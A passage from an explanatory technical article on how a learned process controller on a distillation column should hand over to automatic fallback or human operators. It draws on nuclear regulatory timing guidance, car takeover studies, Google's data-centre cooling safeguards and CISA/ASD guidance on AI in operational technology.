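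Nuclear regulators set a stricter standard. In *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects safety systems to start automatically for faults that develop in less than about 30 minutes. For slower faults, operators of nuclear sites must show that staff have time to detect and diagnose the problem, then plan and complete a response. ONR also cites international guidance that suggests allowing at least 30 minutes before relying on actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions out on the plant. These figures are for nuclear sites, but a response on the column that sends someone to open a valve by hand would also need more time than one made from the control room.

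### Why takeover times from cars do not convert

Researchers have measured human takeover most extensively in automated cars. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles about cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. They define takeover time as the time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way.

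The review cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds and study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The *time budget* is how long the driver has to take over before the car reaches its limit. Budgets recommended in the reviewed studies range from 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the driver, speed and traffic.

These driving times can't be converted to plant times by multiplying by a constant. A driver can usually see the hazard, and the car responds to the brake almost at once. The column's operator may have to phone another unit to find the cause, then wait ten minutes for the pressure to respond. The measurements also stop at different points. The driver's ends at the first steering movement, which corresponds to the operator's first setpoint change, 22 minutes into the column's 32-minute response.

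Results from one car study do not reliably apply even to another. Liang and colleagues calculated a mean time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, less than half the 2.72 seconds from the research literature. They point to differences between real cars and driving simulators, which is a reason to be careful with times from simulated control rooms too.

Some of the review's more general findings may still apply to plants. Takeover times are skewed, with some people taking much longer than average, so engineers should not base a time budget on the average operator. Drivers also need time after their first input. Liang and colleagues used ten of the studies to calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average additional buffer of 6.00 seconds. In a plant, this buffer has to cover the operator's remaining actions and the process's response.

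Liang and colleagues propose that giving drivers more time to take over improves outcomes up to a point, after which outcomes gradually get worse, partly because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. They describe this curve only qualitatively and call for experiments to test it. Plant operators could likewise mistake an OOD warning for a false alarm if it sounds long before any other reading on the screen looks wrong.

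### Responses before a takeover

The control system can respond to a high score before the operator does. The table compares the options for the lighter feedstock, where the controller would lower the reflux from 46.4 to 35.2 tonnes an hour even though 46.4 is still correct.

| Response | Effect on the column | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop doubtful actions | An optimizer rejects moves on which its networks disagree | The networks may agree on a wrong move, and a policy proposes only one action |
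| Narrow the limits | Reflux has to stay within 10% of 0.8 times the feed rate, so it cannot fall below 41.8 | The right setpoint may be outside the limits |
| Slow the moves | A limit of 0.4 tonnes an hour per minute stretches the change from 7 minutes to 28 | Correct moves also slow down |
| Hold the last setpoint | Reflux stays at 46.4 if the hold begins in time | The setpoint becomes wrong if the feed rate changes |
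| Switch to the fallback | The ratio controller sets reflux to 46.4 and follows the feed rate | The ratio may be wrong for an unfamiliar feed |
| Ask the operator | The operator can find out why the readings changed | This is the slowest response |

The milder responses can start at the first high score because a false warning does little harm. In the excursion that began at 02:10, the first high score came at 02:12, when the controller had already lowered the reflux setpoint to 43.2 tonnes an hour. If the system then limited setpoint changes to 0.4 tonnes an hour per minute, the setpoint would be 42.4 when the alarm sounded at 02:14, instead of 40.0. By 02:17, it would be 41.2 instead of 35.2.

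This arrangement reduces the conflict between avoiding nuisance alarms and leaving enough time to respond, because the automatic limit acts at once while the alarm waits for three high scores. In the milder excursion, if slower steam moves meant that pressure reached its limit after 40 minutes instead of 30, the 32-minute response would, on average, come in time.

But slowing the controller can be harmful when its moves are correct. If the feed rate rises by 10 tonnes an hour, the column normally needs 8 tonnes more reflux, which would take 20 minutes at the slower rate. The system should apply the limit only while the score is high and for a few minutes afterwards. It also should not slow a move back towards a setpoint that engineers have designated as safe.

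### Google's cooling safeguards

Google combined several of these responses in an early closed-loop system for cooling its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that operators had entered an earlier version's recommendations by hand and found this too much work. In the new version, neural networks predicted the effects of possible actions every five minutes, and the system sent its choice directly to the plant.

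Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The system estimated its confidence in each possible action and discarded those it had low confidence in. It checked the remaining choice against constraints set by the operators, and the local control system then checked it against its own constraints. The other safeguards were continuous monitoring, constant communication between the cloud and the plant, automatic failover to a neutral state after a constraint violation, smooth transfer during failover, conventional rules as a backup, and a human override that was always available.

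Discarding doubtful actions has an advantage over an alarm because it happens before the actions affect the plant, so the time available to respond hardly matters. But it depends on the confidence estimate, and networks can be confident and wrong. The checks against fixed constraints did not have this weakness, but they could not catch a poor action within the permitted range.

The team also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than it could have used. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that this limited the energy savings, but they report that the savings still grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. They do not report how often each safeguard took effect, so their post shows that using the safeguards together was practical but not which ones were necessary.

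BCOOLER, which grew out of this work, stayed off after an automatic handover until a person switched it back on. This prevents repeated switching when a score hovers around its threshold, but every false handover creates work for someone.

### Automatic fallback or human takeover

An automatic fallback is much faster because no operator has to notice the problem, diagnose it and act manually. In the column's milder excursion, switching at the first high score would take about 12 minutes, including the plant's response, and switching with the three-score timer would take 19, both within 30 minutes.

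Fast automatic fallback also causes false switches. Even with the timer, the column's detector could give about two false alarms a day in normal operation. If each one triggered a switch that cost 200 euros in lost production, the total would be 146,000 euros a year. With two real episodes of trouble a year, the fallback would have to prevent an average loss of 73,000 euros in each to break even. An operator who checks first can avoid many of these switches, so a plant could reserve automatic fallback for excursions that leave too little time for a check.

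Switching too abruptly to the fallback can itself upset the plant. If the learned controller has lowered the reflux to 40.0 tonnes an hour and the fallback setpoint is 46.4, an immediate switch raises the reflux by 16%. A smooth transfer raises the setpoint gradually from its present value. At 0.8 tonnes an hour per minute, this takes 8 minutes, which engineers have to include in the time allowed for the takeover. Keeping the old setpoint in memory does not remove this trade-off between speed and smoothness, because the reflux still has to return to that setpoint.

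The fallback also has to work in the conditions that caused the switch. If the feed flow meter fails and reads 58 tonnes an hour when the true rate is 50, the fallback ratio controller sets the reflux to 46.4 instead of 40, so switching to it leaves the fault in place. Engineers could calculate the fallback's setpoint continuously, without applying it, and compare it with past operation. They should also list which sensors each controller depends on, and prevent an automatic switch to a fallback that relies on a suspect sensor.

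Human takeover has a similar limitation. ONR quotes international guidance that requires designers to assess whether an operator could make an event worse by misdiagnosing it or operating equipment incorrectly. An unfamiliar state makes both errors more likely, particularly if the alarm prompts the operator to act before they have had time to understand the state.

Automatic fallback may also leave operators with less practice. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when the AI fails. If the fallback handles every routine excursion, operators will take over only in the rare cases it can't handle, which are probably the hardest. Regular simulator exercises can replace some of the missing practice. Plants could also schedule manual operation in familiar conditions, but they would lose some of the learned controller's benefit, and operators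 would get no practice with unfamiliar states.

For the column, the evidence favours combining three responses. The system limits the controller's moves at the first high score and alerts the operator if the score stays high. If the operator hasn't responded by a fixed deadline, the system switches to the fallback, provided the fallback's own sensors appear reliable. In the milder excursion, this switch would have to start by minute 12 to allow 8 minutes for a smooth transfer and 10 for the plant to respond. The alarm sounds at minute 9 on average, so the operator would typically have only three minutes, which is enough to notice the alarm but not to diagnose its cause.

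### Official guidance on oversight and fallback

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, with seven other agencies, published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies give an example of a threshold for returning to conventional control, which is the point at which the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements.

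Owners need more than a fallback switch to satisfy the guidance. The agencies want them to add the AI's failure states to their existing safety and incident-response procedures, along with steps for bypassing or replacing the system. Staff should know how to check the AI's outputs with other sensors and what to do if those outputs are invalid. Where AI actively updates control logic, owners should add points where a person can intervene.

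The guidance also advises owners to understand the states in which an AI system can fail, estimate its false positives and false negatives, and compare the false positives with the base rate of true positives. For an OOD detector, that means telling operators that most warnings may be false.

The agencies leave the thresholds and response times to each plant. Their emphasis on performance is useful because an OOD score cannot detect every failure. On the column, a limit on product purity or on the pressure drop across the trays could trigger a response to fouling while T² remains normal. The ratio controller would not help with fouling, so the written response would have to be a cut in the reflux or the feed.
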